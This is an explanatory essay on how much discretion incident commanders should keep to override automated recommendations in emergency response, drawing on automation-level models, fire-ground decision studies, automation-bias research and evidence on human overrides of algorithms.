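# How far automated recommendations should bind commanders in emergency response

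## What analytics offer a commander, and what discretion means

Emergency services use software to support decisions that people once made from radio reports, paper maps and experience. Some of it tracks what is happening, some forecasts what will happen next, and some recommends what to do. The incident commander, who is in charge of the response at the scene, may receive all three during one fire. Every service that adopts such software has to decide how far its commanders may depart from the software's advice, and on what terms. The most important cases are also the hardest to settle, because there is little time and nobody at the scene can check whether the software's information is correct.

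### Three kinds of analytics at one fire

Suppose a wildfire is burning in the hills above a village of 400 people, with a ridge road between the fire and the village. (The fire and its figures are invented.) At three in the afternoon, the commander has six fire engines and a bulldozer, enough to hold the road or evacuate the village, but not both. To hold the road, the crews would clear and burn off the vegetation beside it so that the fire would have no fuel when it arrived.

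A commander begins with a size-up, the first report on conditions at the scene. The checklist in the National Wildfire Coordinating Group's *Incident Response Pocket Guide* (2025), published for American crews, includes the weather, the best access routes, the assets at risk, any special hazards and the need for more resources. Software can add to that list in three ways.

Descriptive analytics reports what has happened or is happening. Here it would show the fire's edge as an aircraft mapped it at 2.20, the position of every engine, and the places where crews have stopped the fire. Predictive analytics estimates what is likely to happen. Here it would estimate that the front, moving at 1.5 kilometres an hour, will reach the first houses in four hours if nothing stops it. Prescriptive analytics recommends an action, usually by running an optimisation or a simulation against objectives that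 someone stated beforehand, such as saving lives, saving houses and keeping crews out of danger. Its output might be a single line advising the commander to hold the ridge road and to start evacuating at 4.30 if the work there is unfinished.

Each kind depends on the one before it. Modellers check forecasts against records of where past fires went and where crews stopped them, and the optimiser then works from the forecast, so an error in one kind carries into the next. In the invented fire, the village needs two and a half hours to empty and the crews need an hour to prepare the road. If the front is six kilometres away and moving at 1.5 kilometres an hour, the commander has four hours, which leaves an hour and a half to spare. That is enough to prepare the road and still evacuate if the work goes badly. But the six-kilometre figure dates from 2.20. By three o'clock the fire is a kilometre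 closer and will arrive in three hours and twenty minutes, so the spare time is fifty minutes, less than the road work takes. If the wind has also pushed the speed up to two kilometres an hour, there is no spare time and the evacuation has to start now, but the screen still shows "hold the ridge road".

The error also becomes harder to see as it passes from map to forecast to recommendation. A map can show the time of the flight and a forecast can give a range, but a recommendation is one sentence that includes neither unless the designers add them. Prescriptive software can also introduce its own errors through its objectives. If the objectives don't account for the village's nursing home, whose residents take far longer to move, the advice will be bad even if the map and forecast are perfect.

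Definitions of the types of analytics vary slightly. INFORMS's *Making effective decisions in real time* (2016), a magazine article from the professional society for operations research, extends descriptive analytics to cover why something occurred. It also defines prescriptive analytics as software that "automates or recommends specific actions", which for a fire service are two very different purchases. The commander still gives the order if a tool only recommends holding the road, but a tool that automates the choice issues the order itself.

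### Stages and levels of automation

Sorting software by its kind of analysis leaves out who decides. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) addresses this with a scheme that researchers still use and criticize. It divides the work into four stages: information acquisition (gathering data), information analysis (working out what the data mean, including what will happen next), decision selection (choosing what to do) and action implementation (doing it). A machine can do all, some or none of the work at each stage, and its share can differ from stage to stage. A wildfire system might collect all its imagery without human help and leave the choice of tactics entirely to the commander.

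The model has a ten-level scale for the choice of action. At level one, the human works unaided. At levels two to four, the computer offers every option, then a short list, then one suggestion. At level five, it carries out the suggestion if the human approves, and at level six it acts unless the human vetoes within a set time. Levels seven to nine differ mainly in how much the human hears afterwards, and at level ten the machine acts alone. Later researchers use the term "degree of automation" to cover both how late in the decision process a machine acts and how much authority it has there.

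Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to judge any proposed level of automation first by its effect on human performance, and only then by the machine's reliability and the harm a wrong action could do, because automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". A commander who used to choose a tactic now has to check a recommended one, which may be harder to do well.

A machine's ability and its authority are easily confused but different. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI systems that keep computer services running, ranks each system by the strongest thing it does without a new human decision. A simple controller that may carry out one pre-approved repair has less ability but more authority than software that selects its own diagnostic queries but cannot change anything. Similarly, a crude smoke sensor wired to a village siren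 can trigger an evacuation, while an excellent fire-spread model that only draws maps does not bind anyone.

The kinds of analytics roughly match the first three stages. Descriptive tools belong mostly to information acquisition, though merging aircraft, satellite and radio reports into one map already requires some analysis of which reports to believe. Predictive tools belong to information analysis, and prescriptive tools to decision selection. No kind of analytics corresponds to action implementation; software enters that stage when somebody gives it the power to send an order.

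The distinction between prediction and recommendation is least clear when a forecast comes with an alarm. Suppose a fire-spread model triggers an alarm whenever the chance of fire reaching a village passes 10 per cent. The alarm is formally a prediction, but evacuating at 10 per cent makes sense only if leaving people in the path of a real fire is at least nine times as bad as evacuating them unnecessarily, because at nine to one the expected losses balance (0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1). Whoever set the threshold made that judgement, and so made part of the commander's decision.

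Some specialists would drop the whole scheme. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning question whether the model predicts much and whether existing data on human performance can support design decisions in complex work. They also doubt that such frameworks help anyone design or run highly automated systems. This is a serious objection to choosing a design by picking a level from a chart, and it has to be answered with laboratory experiments. It is a weaker objection to using the stages only to describe who does what.

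### A ladder of discretion

Discretion is the range of actions a decision-maker may choose without permission, formal justification or penalty. An override is a human decision to act against an automated recommendation. The burden an override places on the commander defines a scale of seven levels, each leaving less discretion than the one before.

| Rung | What the software does at the ridge road | What the commander must do to act otherwise |
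|---|---|---|
| 1. Information only | Shows the fire's edge and the forecast | Nothing, since there is no recommendation |
| 2. Ranked options | Lists holding the road, evacuating and splitting the crews, with a score for each | Choose a lower option, or one that is missing from the list |
| 3. One recommendation | Displays "hold the road" | Give a different order |
| 4. Default | Enters "hold the road" as the plan, ready for the commander to confirm | Replace the plan before confirming it |
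| 5. Override with reasons or consent | Enters the same plan and blocks changes to it | Write down reasons, or obtain a superior's agreement |
| 6. Action unless vetoed | Sends the crews to the road after two minutes | Veto within the two minutes |
| 7. Automatic action | Sends the crews at once | Countermand an order already under way |

The ten-level scale of 2000 has no counterpart to the requirement for reasons or consent, because that requirement comes almost entirely from the employer's rules rather than from the machine. A service can therefore move its commanders from rung 3 to rung 5 by issuing a memo.

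The sharpest break comes between rungs 5 and 6. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, also separates systems in which human approval is part of the decision from those in which a human supervises and may step in. If the commander is distracted, the action is delayed on rungs up to 5 but goes ahead on rung 6, where not responding is in effect approval. The paper keeps high-consequence decisions with humans, and it accepts high autonomy only where people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take back control in time. Two minutes at the ridge road would probably be too short for that.

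A level of automation usually applies to one function rather than a whole system. The same service could let software page off-duty crews automatically but only rank the options for the ridge road, leaving the choice to the commander.

A commander may also have options besides obeying or refusing a recommendation. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, uses the example of air traffic control, where a controller may accept a recommendation, override it, modify it, seek verification from pilots or colleagues, temporarily switch off some functions, or refer the problem to technical support. The framework also allows authority to be divided, with controllers making the immediate decisions for their sectors and supervisors deciding whether the system runs at all. At the ridge, the commander might accept the plan but keep two engines in the village, or radio the nearest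 crew to ask what they can see before acting.

### Discretion on paper and in practice

*Dimensions of Discretion* (Hupe, 2013) starts from the point that front-line staff give public policy its final form, and concludes that the concept of discretion has many facets. It matters a good deal to a commander whether discretion is formal, meaning the rules grant it, or discretion in practice, meaning the commander can actually use it under the pressure of an incident.

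Time, liability and habit all narrow a commander's discretion to override a recommendation. A two-minute veto is of little use to a commander who spends those two minutes talking to a crew in trouble. Liability discourages overrides because the blame falls unevenly. If the commander follows the recommendation and the fire jumps the road, the vendor, the modellers and the service share the blame, but if the commander overrides it and the village burns, the log shows only the commander's name. Overriding therefore takes courage, even though no rule forbids it. Commanders also get used to accepting recommendations, and after forty sound ones, few people check the next one carefully.

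Participants in *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a study of emergency medical workers, voiced a related fear that AI would constrain their judgement and erode their skills. One spoke of clinicians becoming "bodies that move other bodies around". The study recommends presenting the software as a consultant that gives its clinical reasons and that staff can override based on what they know about the situation. It also recommends keeping AI guidance to a minimum during emergencies and withdrawing it as a clinician gains experience.

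Commanders can also have more freedom in practice than the rules grant, for example when they have lost the data link or have learned to swipe alerts away. The compliance rate, the share of recommendations or alerts that people follow, is therefore a poor measure of discretion on its own. A rate of 95 per cent could mean either that commanders agree with good advice or that they dare not refuse bad advice.

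### Following too much and following too little

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to overlook what it misses, despite other available evidence. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, distinguishes two errors. People commit an error of commission when they follow a wrong instruction without checking it or despite contrary signs, as when a commander holds the road on the software's advice while a crew is reporting flames on the near side. They commit an error of omission when they fail to notice a problem because the aid didn't detect it, as when nobody notices a second fire because it is missing from the map.

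Students often made both errors in one of Skitka's experiments. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights, and half the students had an aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. Out of 100 events, the aid gave no alert for six and a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that their gauges could not. Those with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events without alerts, while those without it missed 0.18 of the same six. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81 per cent when it was 94, so blind faith does not explain their errors. The aided group still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68, which shows that an aid can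 raise average performance while making its own failures more dangerous.

These were students at a desktop computer, but *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, found automation bias in experts as well as novices and in teams as well as individuals. It concluded that training and instructions do not prevent the bias. The review also found that people monitor automation less well when other tasks compete for their attention, as they do for most of a commander's day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that the bias persists with new AI tools, though its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

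Better software may make the bias worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares the US Military Academy with the general public, cites an earlier review in which people made more such errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathologists, notes that time pressure increased dependence on automation in some experiments and reduced it in others.

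Commanders can also make the opposite error and disregard good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of work on humans and AI, describes people who stick to their own often inferior intuition even after seeing evidence that the algorithm does better. The review treats automation bias as often the more dangerous error, but *What is Human in Judgment?* argues that aversion can do just as much harm. Which error is worse depends on the tool. When the software is usually better than the person, rejecting its advice leads to more deaths than following it. When the software relies on a map that is forty minutes old, the reverse may be true. Moving commanders up the ladder makes them less likely to disregard good advice but more prone to automation bias.

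### Commander and dispatcher

A dispatcher works in a control room, assessing calls or deciding which units to send. *Fire Terminology*, a US Forest Service glossary, defines dispatch as carrying out a command decision to move resources from one place to another, and a dispatcher as someone who takes reports of fires, confirms their locations and promptly provides people and equipment. American wildfire agencies treat this as a separate job, with its own document, NWCG's *Incident Position Standards for Initial Attack Dispatcher* (2025). The incident commander, by contrast, makes the operational decisions. *Operational Decision Making*, an article in the trade publication Fire Engineering, compares the command system to a vehicle driven by those decisions.

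A dispatcher learns about an emergency mostly through a telephone and a screen, and much of that information also reaches the software. The commander at the ridge can see the smoke lean over, hear the strain in a crew leader's voice and remember how this valley burned before. The optimiser has none of this information, so a commander has better grounds than a dispatcher for overriding it. Commanders' decisions are also harder to study. A dispatcher makes many similar decisions in a week, which an experimenter can randomise and count, while a commander may face the choice between the road and the village once in a career. Most trials of decision software have therefore studied dispatchers and clinicians, and anyone who applies their results to commanders has to argue that the jobs are similar in the relevant respect.

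## How incident commanders decide: interviews and field observation

The case for letting commanders override software rests on the quality of their judgement, so it matters how they decide. Researchers who interviewed and filmed fire officers found that commanders rarely list their options, score each one on factors such as cost and risk, and pick the best. Standard theories of decision-making describe that process, and prescriptive software works in much the same way.

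### Choosing without comparing

Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 American fire officers for the US Army, which wanted to know how experts decide under extreme time pressure. The officers averaged 23 years of firefighting and described 32 incidents, nearly all of them fires, that had tested them as commanders.

Each officer first told the whole story without interruption. The interviewers then rebuilt the timeline and went through it decision by decision, asking what the officer had known, what else was possible and why the officer made that choice. A moment counted as a decision point if at least two courses of action existed, even if the officer had thought of only one. Officers often couldn't name an alternative, so the interviewers asked what a foolish novice might have tried, and sometimes suggested one themselves.

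This produced 156 decision points. At 127 of them (81 per cent), the officer recognised a familiar type of situation and knew what to do. At 18 points the officer compared options, and at the remaining 11 the officer had to invent a response. The officers estimated that 122 of the decisions took less than a minute, not counting the time they had already spent working out what was going on. The researchers had expected commanders under pressure to compare only two options, which they considered a radical idea, but at most decision points the officers did not compare options at all.

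The researchers also had a category for choosing among options that somebody else had supplied, but no decisions fell into it. This is partly because nobody in the 1980s was giving commanders a ranked list of options during a fire. Some prescriptive software does provide such a list, and these officers' habits would not have prepared them to use one.

Klein and colleagues called the usual process a recognition-primed decision. The commander takes in cues at the scene, such as the colour of the smoke and the type of building, and matches them to a prototype, a general pattern formed from many similar incidents. The prototype comes with expectations about what should happen next and a list of possible actions, with the most typical first. If the match is good, the commander acts. If something doesn't fit, the commander imagines carrying out the first action, then uses it, changes it, or drops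 it and tries the next. The commander stops searching at the first action that seems workable, which may not be the best available.

One rescue shows the process and its main weakness. A semi-conscious woman was hanging from the supports of a road sign on a highway overpass, and two firefighters had climbed out to hold her. The commander thought of the standard harness, imagined fitting it, and realised that the crew would have to turn her over, which was dangerous for everyone. He rejected a second standard device for the same reason, failed to think of a safe new way to use it, and settled on a ladder belt, which fastens from behind. He decided in less than a minute. But ladder belts are made for firefighters in thick coats, and the woman slipped out of the belt and fell, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander realised only later that he could have secured her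 with an ordinary rope. Software that listed all the equipment on the truck would have included the rope, though he might not have had time to read the list.

Commanders also realize they have misread a situation when it doesn't match their expectations. Another officer led a crew into a burning house and aimed water at what looked like the source of the fire. The water had little effect, and the house was becoming very hot and oddly quiet. He didn't know what was happening, but he ordered everyone out, and the floor collapsed within a minute. The fire was in the basement. The officer credited a sixth sense, while the researchers thought he had noticed that the heat, the sound and the effect of the water didn't fit together. Either way, he couldn't have explained his order when he gave it. A rule that makes commanders write down their reasons before overriding a recommendation would work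 badly in a case like this.

Recognition depends on relevant experience, and it failed when the officers had none. One fire, at an oil pumping station in midwinter, burned for a week and accounted for 22 of the 156 decision points. The local crews had never seen anything like it. They compared options at 8 of the 22 points, almost always in group discussions, whereas officers at the other incidents compared options at only 10 of 134. The deliberation did them little good. They floundered for two days, spent the third planning, and eventually brought in consultants who had fought such fires and immediately saw what to do. For *Enhancing Decision Making During Initial Operations at Surge Events*, Duggan (2012) surveyed a panel of experienced commanders over three rounds. He similarly concluded that a seasoned chief can become a novice in an unfamiliar emergency, and he listed 18 signs that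 an incident is ceasing to be routine.

The figure of 81 per cent is rough, because it is a share of the decision points that the researchers identified, and including more routine moments would have raised it. Some of the incidents were more than five years old, and people can't always report how they reached a decision, even when they remember the event well. The researchers also didn't formally test whether two people would classify the same decision in the same way. However, the interviewers looked first for deliberate comparison and accepted another account only when they couldn't find it, so they were hardly seeking the result they got. The researchers offered the model as a hypothesis and didn't try to judge whether the officers' decisions were correct.

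### What helmet cameras recorded

*An investigation of operational decision making in situ* (Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey, 2015) relied much less on memory. The researchers fitted cameras to the helmets of 23 incident commanders from six British fire services and recorded 33 incidents, including house fires, road accidents and a coach crash with more than 60 casualties. British doctrine at the time taught commanders to assess the situation, form a plan and then carry it out, and the researchers wanted to see whether commanders followed this sequence.

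Two of the researchers, both serving fire officers, coded the footage into three activities. Gathering information ("No sign of any fire or smoke in the back") counted as situation assessment. Setting priorities or discussing what to do counted as plan formulation, and giving or supervising orders counted as plan execution. The two agreed on more than 95 per cent of the sequences in three excerpts that both scored. Within 24 hours of each incident, the commander watched the footage and explained what they had been thinking, and the researchers used these explanations to check the coding.

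In 27 of the 33 incidents, the commander went straight from first assessing the situation to acting, without an explicit plan in between. This pattern continued as the incidents went on. When only the first incident for each commander is counted, assessment led directly to action about 78 per cent of the time. An average incident contained about 41 episodes of assessment and 17 of execution, but fewer than six of planning. When commanders made a plan, they were as likely to go back for more information as to carry it out, although those with more years in their current post were more likely to carry it out.

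Lack of time doesn't seem to explain why commanders skipped the planning stage. They skipped it about equally often at the 11 incidents where lives depended on speed, the nine dangerous incidents where there was no hurry, and the 13 low-risk ones. These are small groups of very mixed incidents, so the researchers could have missed a difference. Still, the result suggests that giving commanders more time will not by itself make them compare options.

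A camera can't record silent thought, so a commander who plans while walking around a building will appear to have gone directly from looking to acting. The interview afterwards can only partly correct this. This limitation makes it harder to interpret a difference between the two studies. In Klein's model, a commander with doubts tests an action by imagining how it will turn out. Cohen-Hatton and colleagues looked for signs of such anticipation just before each order or plan and found few. Commanders may imagine the consequences without saying so, or they may often skip this step. If they skip it, a forecast of an order's consequences would give them something they lack.

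The camera study didn't measure the quality of the decisions either. It shows that commanders depart from the official sequence, but whether to retrain them or rewrite the doctrine depends on whether the sequence works better than what they do now. British services later took a middle course with a decision control process that built on this research.

Cohen-Hatton and colleagues also describe earlier work by Rake and Njå in Norway and Sweden. In observations and interviews about real incidents, 22 commanders seemed to act mostly by habit and procedure, but 28 commanders who discussed hypothetical incidents showed more signs of deliberation. Commanders may therefore seem more reflective when discussing an imaginary fire than they would be at a real one, which is a reason for caution about any survey of what they would do.

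### Which information commanders believe

Recognising a situation correctly depends on believing the right reports. Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness (QASA) measures how people sort true information from false. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to follow. After an exercise, commanders mark a series of statements about the incident as true or false and say how confident they are.

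The method separates knowledge from bias. Suppose there are 12 true statements and 12 false ones. One commander accepts eight of the true statements and one of the false, while another accepts 11 of the true and four of the false. Both have 19 answers right, but the first has a conservative bias and tends to reject things that are true, and the second has a liberal bias and tends to accept things that are false. (These scores are invented.)

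Sallis, Catherwood and colleagues (2022), in *Situation Awareness and Habitual or Resting Bias*, tested 19 British incident commanders in realistic simulations of a school fire and a care facility fire, held about a year apart. The exercises were professional assessments, and a commander who failed could lose status and pay. In each simulation, 12 commanders showed a conservative bias. The other seven showed a liberal bias in the first simulation. In the second, six showed a liberal bias and one showed no bias. In an earlier study of 50 firefighters, only six showed no bias.

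The researchers suggest that each person has a "resting bias" to which they return under pressure. The evidence for this is weak. Bias scores from the two simulations were modestly correlated (0.335, just inside the usual threshold for statistical significance), and 11 of the 19 commanders leaned the same way both times. But most commanders leaned conservative in each simulation, so about ten matches would be expected by chance alone. Earlier tabletop exercises had found no consistency. The researchers argue that those exercises weren't stressful enough to bring out people's habits, which is possible, but a sample of 19 is too small to settle the question.

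Commanders who felt confident in the first simulation tended to feel confident in the second, but their confidence was not significantly related to how much they knew in either. The sample was too small to rule out a modest link, but a service would still be unwise to treat a commander's confidence as good evidence that an override is justified.

Nobody in these exercises used a recommendation system, but the biases could plausibly carry over to automated warnings. A commander with a conservative bias might dismiss a correct warning, and one with a liberal bias might act on a false one. Klein and colleagues describe a factory fire where something like the first error occurred. A captain on the roof reported that it was becoming dangerous and that the fire was getting out of hand. The commander, who didn't usually work with him, seemed to give the report little weight, and the captain had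 to climb down and repeat it face to face, which isn't possible with a message on a screen.

### Risk and framing

Commanders who agree on the facts may still choose differently because they tolerate different risks or have heard the choice described differently. Much of the evidence comes from surveys of American wildfire managers. They accept more risk when a choice is presented as a way to reduce losses than when the same outcomes are presented as gains. They also pay more attention to the danger to crews when it is described vividly than when it is given in numbers. A plan that saves 40 of 100 houses also loses 60, so whoever writes the text of an automated recommendation could influence whether a commander accepts that plan or chooses a riskier one.

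Earlier decisions affect how managers use a forecast. In one experiment, researchers described a two-day-old wildfire to 182 US Forest Service managers, who had worked in fire for an average of 24 years. The managers had to choose between direct attack, building a line along the fire's edge, and indirect attack, building it some distance away. The researchers randomly told some managers that the first crews had attacked directly and the others that the crews had attacked indirectly. Each manager then saw nine sets of three scenarios, with different weather and times of year, and said in which scenario in each set, if any, they would most support changing tactics.

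Most of the managers favoured indirect attack from the beginning. In 48 per cent of the sets where they inherited an indirect attack, they kept it in all three scenarios. In 92 per cent of the sets where they inherited a direct attack, they were willing to abandon it in at least one. The starting point also changed how much each piece of information mattered. For managers considering a switch to direct attack, the time of year was about twice as important as the rain forecast. For those considering a switch away from it, rain was the most important factor. In some scenarios, managers preferred to continue with whatever the first crews had been doing, direct or indirect. This may be sensible when changing tactics has serious drawbacks, but it suggests that commanders could also tend to keep a plan that software had already entered.

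Tolerance for risk also varies between countries. In *Contrasting safety attitudes, behaviors and practices in US and UK firefighters*, Kambarian, Butler and colleagues showed the same photograph of a burning house to 1,123 incident commanders, 442 of them American and 681 British. The commanders rated their opening strategy from 0 (fully defensive, with very little risk to firefighters) to 100 (fully offensive, with very high risk). They gave one rating for an empty house, one for a house that might be occupied, and one for a house with people trapped inside and talking to the control room.

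The Americans chose a riskier strategy in all three cases. Five per cent of the Americans and one per cent of the British chose 100 every time, even for the empty house. The respondents were volunteers, recruited largely online and through professional networks, and their choices were hypothetical. But if the difference is real, an optimiser that British officers find sensible could seem too cautious to American ones. Its designers have to decide how much danger to firefighters is acceptable, and experienced commanders disagree about that.

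### What responders say about AI advice

Interviews and surveys about AI mostly record what emergency workers want or fear. They don't show commanders at a fire accepting or overriding a recommendation.

In an early study, *Exploring the Integration of AI Decision Support in the Philadelphia Fire Department*, Richio (2024) reports interviews with 12 members of the department, who averaged nearly 14 years of service. More than 80 per cent wanted better information, such as a building's stability, the hazards inside it and each firefighter's location. More than 60 per cent worried that people would come to depend on the software. The interviewees expected the incident commander to keep the final decision, and many advised starting with administrative tasks or other uses where mistakes would do little harm.

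One of the 12 called AI another tool and said that "the decision is still mine", but he also wanted the whole department to use it consistently: "We can't have people doing what they wanna do." These aims are hard to combine, and every service that adopts such software will face the same conflict. Crews can't predict what the next commander will do if each is free to ignore the software, but forbidding commanders to ignore it takes the decision away from them.

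Richio belongs to the department and knew most of the people he interviewed, so they may have told him what they thought a colleague wanted to hear. They also mainly discussed tools the department had not yet adopted. Their answers help predict what commanders would resist, but are little evidence of whether a commander who insists on having the final word would use it during an incident at three in the morning.

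Later studies cover more people but are further from the commander's job. In July 2025 CPSE, an American body that accredits fire departments, surveyed fire chiefs and other key staff about how they used AI. According to FireRescue1's *Strategic Scan insights*, many departments already used it for administrative work but were more cautious about training and operations. The survey is evidence of reported use, but drafting a report with AI is weak evidence about taking its advice at a fire. The 25 emergency medical workers interviewed for *From 911 to Hospital* feared for their judgement and skills. Two were chiefs in a large fire department, but the interviews concerned care for patients.

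*Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (Yamazoe and Yamaguchi, 2026) surveyed 34 fire service staff at one station in Himeji, Japan, about self-driving ambulances and who should be responsible for what the vehicles do. The staff trusted such an ambulance less on an emergency run than on an ordinary journey and were less willing to ride in it. But when asked who was primarily responsible, 30 of the 34 gave the same answer for both kinds of journey, and the most common choice was the crew on board. If commanders think the same way about automated recommendations, they will expect to take the blame for advice they doubted but followed. However, the survey was about driving, and it didn't test how people behave when the ambulance makes a mistake.

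### Advice that arrives after the decision

If commanders usually decide within a minute, a tool that compares options may produce its recommendation after crews have started moving. Following it then means reversing an order, which is harder than choosing in the first place. Crews have to stop, pack up their hoses and move, perhaps with the fire now between them and the new position. A commander who keeps to the original plan may look stubborn to someone reading the log, even if changing it would have done more harm than good.

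Klein and colleagues predicted that commanders under time pressure would ignore tools that offer options, or would perform worse with them, but that tools for improving situation awareness would help. Their interviews couldn't test this, since none of the officers had used either kind. Judging by the steps of a recognition-primed decision, though, software could be useful in two ways. As one of the Philadelphia firefighters suggested, it could send details of the building to the first officer while the engine is still on the road, before the officer has recognized any pattern. It could also warn that something expected hasn't happened. At one fire, the smoke should have turned whitish within about a minute if the water was reaching the source, and it didn't.

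Software could also test the action the commander has already chosen. At the ridge, the commander orders the engines to the road, and the software displays a warning that the map is out of date and that preparing the road would no longer leave enough time to evacuate the village. The commander can see the problems with the plan without reading a list of options or comparing scores.

Tools that compare options are more likely to help in emergencies that last for days. The officers at the pumping station had time to study a ranked list and no familiar pattern to follow, so they had little to lose by consulting the list. However, a fire that is new to every officer in the district may also be unlike anything in the software's data.

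## When an override should be allowed: the theory

Commanders mostly decide by recognising familiar situations, and sometimes the situation they recognise calls for a different action from the one the software recommends. A service needs a policy for these disagreements in advance. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about whether people should be free to overrule a formula, and more recently economists and computer scientists have tried to work out when doing so improves decisions. Most of this work is about clinicians, judges and hypothetical employers, and very little concerns commanders, so a service can consider its arguments but can't directly adopt its results.

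### The case for binding rules

The argument for binding commanders is that a formula predicts at least as well as an expert given the same evidence, and that experts who may overrule the formula do so too often and on the wrong occasions, and so lose some of its accuracy. On this view, nobody can tell in advance which overrides will be good, so a service that wants the best results should make its commanders follow the formula.

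The claim about accuracy goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl, who in 1954 reviewed about 20 studies comparing forecasts by people, mostly clinical psychologists, with those from simple statistical models. The outcomes included success in education, reoffending and violence. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that the models were more accurate in almost every study, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had. A later analysis covered 136 studies, most of them in clinical psychology and medicine. The models did better in 63, the clinicians did better in eight, and the other 65 showed no difference.

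Much of the formulas' advantage comes from consistency. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then built a formula to imitate each clinician and compared their accuracy on new cases. The formula was almost always more accurate, even though it used only the clinician's own way of weighing the test scores, because it applied those weights identically every time while the clinician's weighting varied.

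In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, the philosophers Bishop and Trout draw a "Golden Rule" from this record: formulas are at least as reliable as experts. They limit the rule to social predictions where both have the same evidence, so it can apply to whether a defendant will reoffend but not to whether a burning roof will hold.

The best evidence about overrides comes from bail judges. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large American city where an algorithm estimates the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again, and recommends release or detention. Judges often overrode it. To find out whether the overrides were right, the researchers had to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released. Cases reached the judges more or less at random, so the records of lenient judges could help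 with this estimate. The researchers also compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge who was merely more lenient would not look less accurate.

Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than chance. On average, their discretion raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15 per cent.

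The remaining 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm, which weakens the claim that nobody can identify good overrides. They had about as many years of experience as the others, so seniority would not have identified them. They differed in how they used facts the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing that someone else on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. Similarly, a commander whose last fire jumped a road might distrust the next plan to hold a fire at a road.

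### The case for discretion

The opposing argument is that a formula can weigh only the facts it receives, is designed to serve only certain objectives, and is reliable only for cases like those used to build it. A commander can sometimes see that the formula lacks an important fact or objective, or that the present case is too different from those earlier ones. Forcing the commander to follow the recommendation then causes harm that somebody at the scene could have prevented.

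Meehl himself gave the standard example of a fact missing from a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90 per cent chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then you learn that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would override the formula. This doesn't contradict the record of formulas beating experts, because the person now has evidence that the formula lacks.

A broken leg is a decisive fact that anyone can check. At the ridge, the equivalent might be that the software's plan depends on a bulldozer that has lost a track and can't move. But people who are free to look for such facts also mistake unimportant facts for decisive ones. The weaker bail judges gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, which predicted little. Allowing overrides only for facts that a second person could confirm would prevent many of these mistakes, but it would also have ruled out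 the order to leave the house with the basement fire.

A commander can accept the software's forecast completely and still prefer a different plan because they have other objectives. For example, the optimiser may count only houses saved, while the commander also cares about a crew that has worked for 18 hours. Meehl's comparisons don't bear on this kind of disagreement, since the clinicians and the formulas were predicting the same thing. But a person's private objectives may be worse than the official ones, as when a hiring manager wants to discriminate. Where a service can foresee the conflict, it would do better to settle the objective openly and put it into the software than to leave it to each commander during the emergency.

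Kahneman and Klein list what a trustworthy algorithm needs, including an adequate list of variables, a reliably measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, and little chance that changing conditions will make the algorithm obsolete. An unfamiliar situation, such as a new kind of building or a record drought, could fail to meet several of these requirements at once. The commander would then have good reason to doubt the software, but may be equally new to the situation.

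### Two conditions for trusting intuition

Gary Klein, who led the interviews with American fire officers, has spent much of his career studying the successes of expert intuition, and Daniel Kahneman spent much of his studying its errors. They expected to disagree but settled on two conditions for trusting it. The environment must have stable links between the cues a person can notice and what happens next, and the person must have had the chance to learn those links through long practice and quick, clear feedback. They do not accept confidence as a substitute, because a mistaken intuition can feel as convincing as a skilled one.

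House fires meet both conditions fairly well. Kahneman and Klein say firefighting has "fairly high validity", their term for regularity, and think it very likely that a building shows early signs before it collapses. Feedback is often quick, since officers can see whether water is knocking the flames down. Feedback is poorer when officers can't see how the alternative would have turned out. For example, an officer who keeps crews outside a house doesn't learn whether they could have searched it safely.

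Wildfires only partly meet the conditions. Over a few minutes, slope, wind and vegetation give an experienced commander good cues. But emptying a village takes hours, and the outcome may depend on a wind change that nobody at the ridge can predict. The feedback is also ambiguous, because if the fire stops at the road, the crews may not know whether their work stopped it or the wind dropped. The US Forest Service's *Findings From the Wildland Firefighters Human Factors Workshop*, from a 1995 meeting, describes the choice between engaging a fire and withdrawing as "vague to firefighters" and calls for good debriefing after difficult cases.

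This doesn't automatically favour the software. *Wildfire decision support tools*, which reports interviews with 27 American wildfire and fire weather professionals, lists unreliable output as one of the barriers to using the models.

Kahneman and Klein also note that professionals are usually skilled at some of their tasks and not at others, which they call fractionated expertise. Weather forecasters, for instance, predict temperature better than hail. A commander might read the flames near the crew very well but be poor at predicting where the fire front will be at nightfall. It would then make sense to allow overrides about the nearby flames and restrict overrides about the front's later position, whatever the commander's rank.

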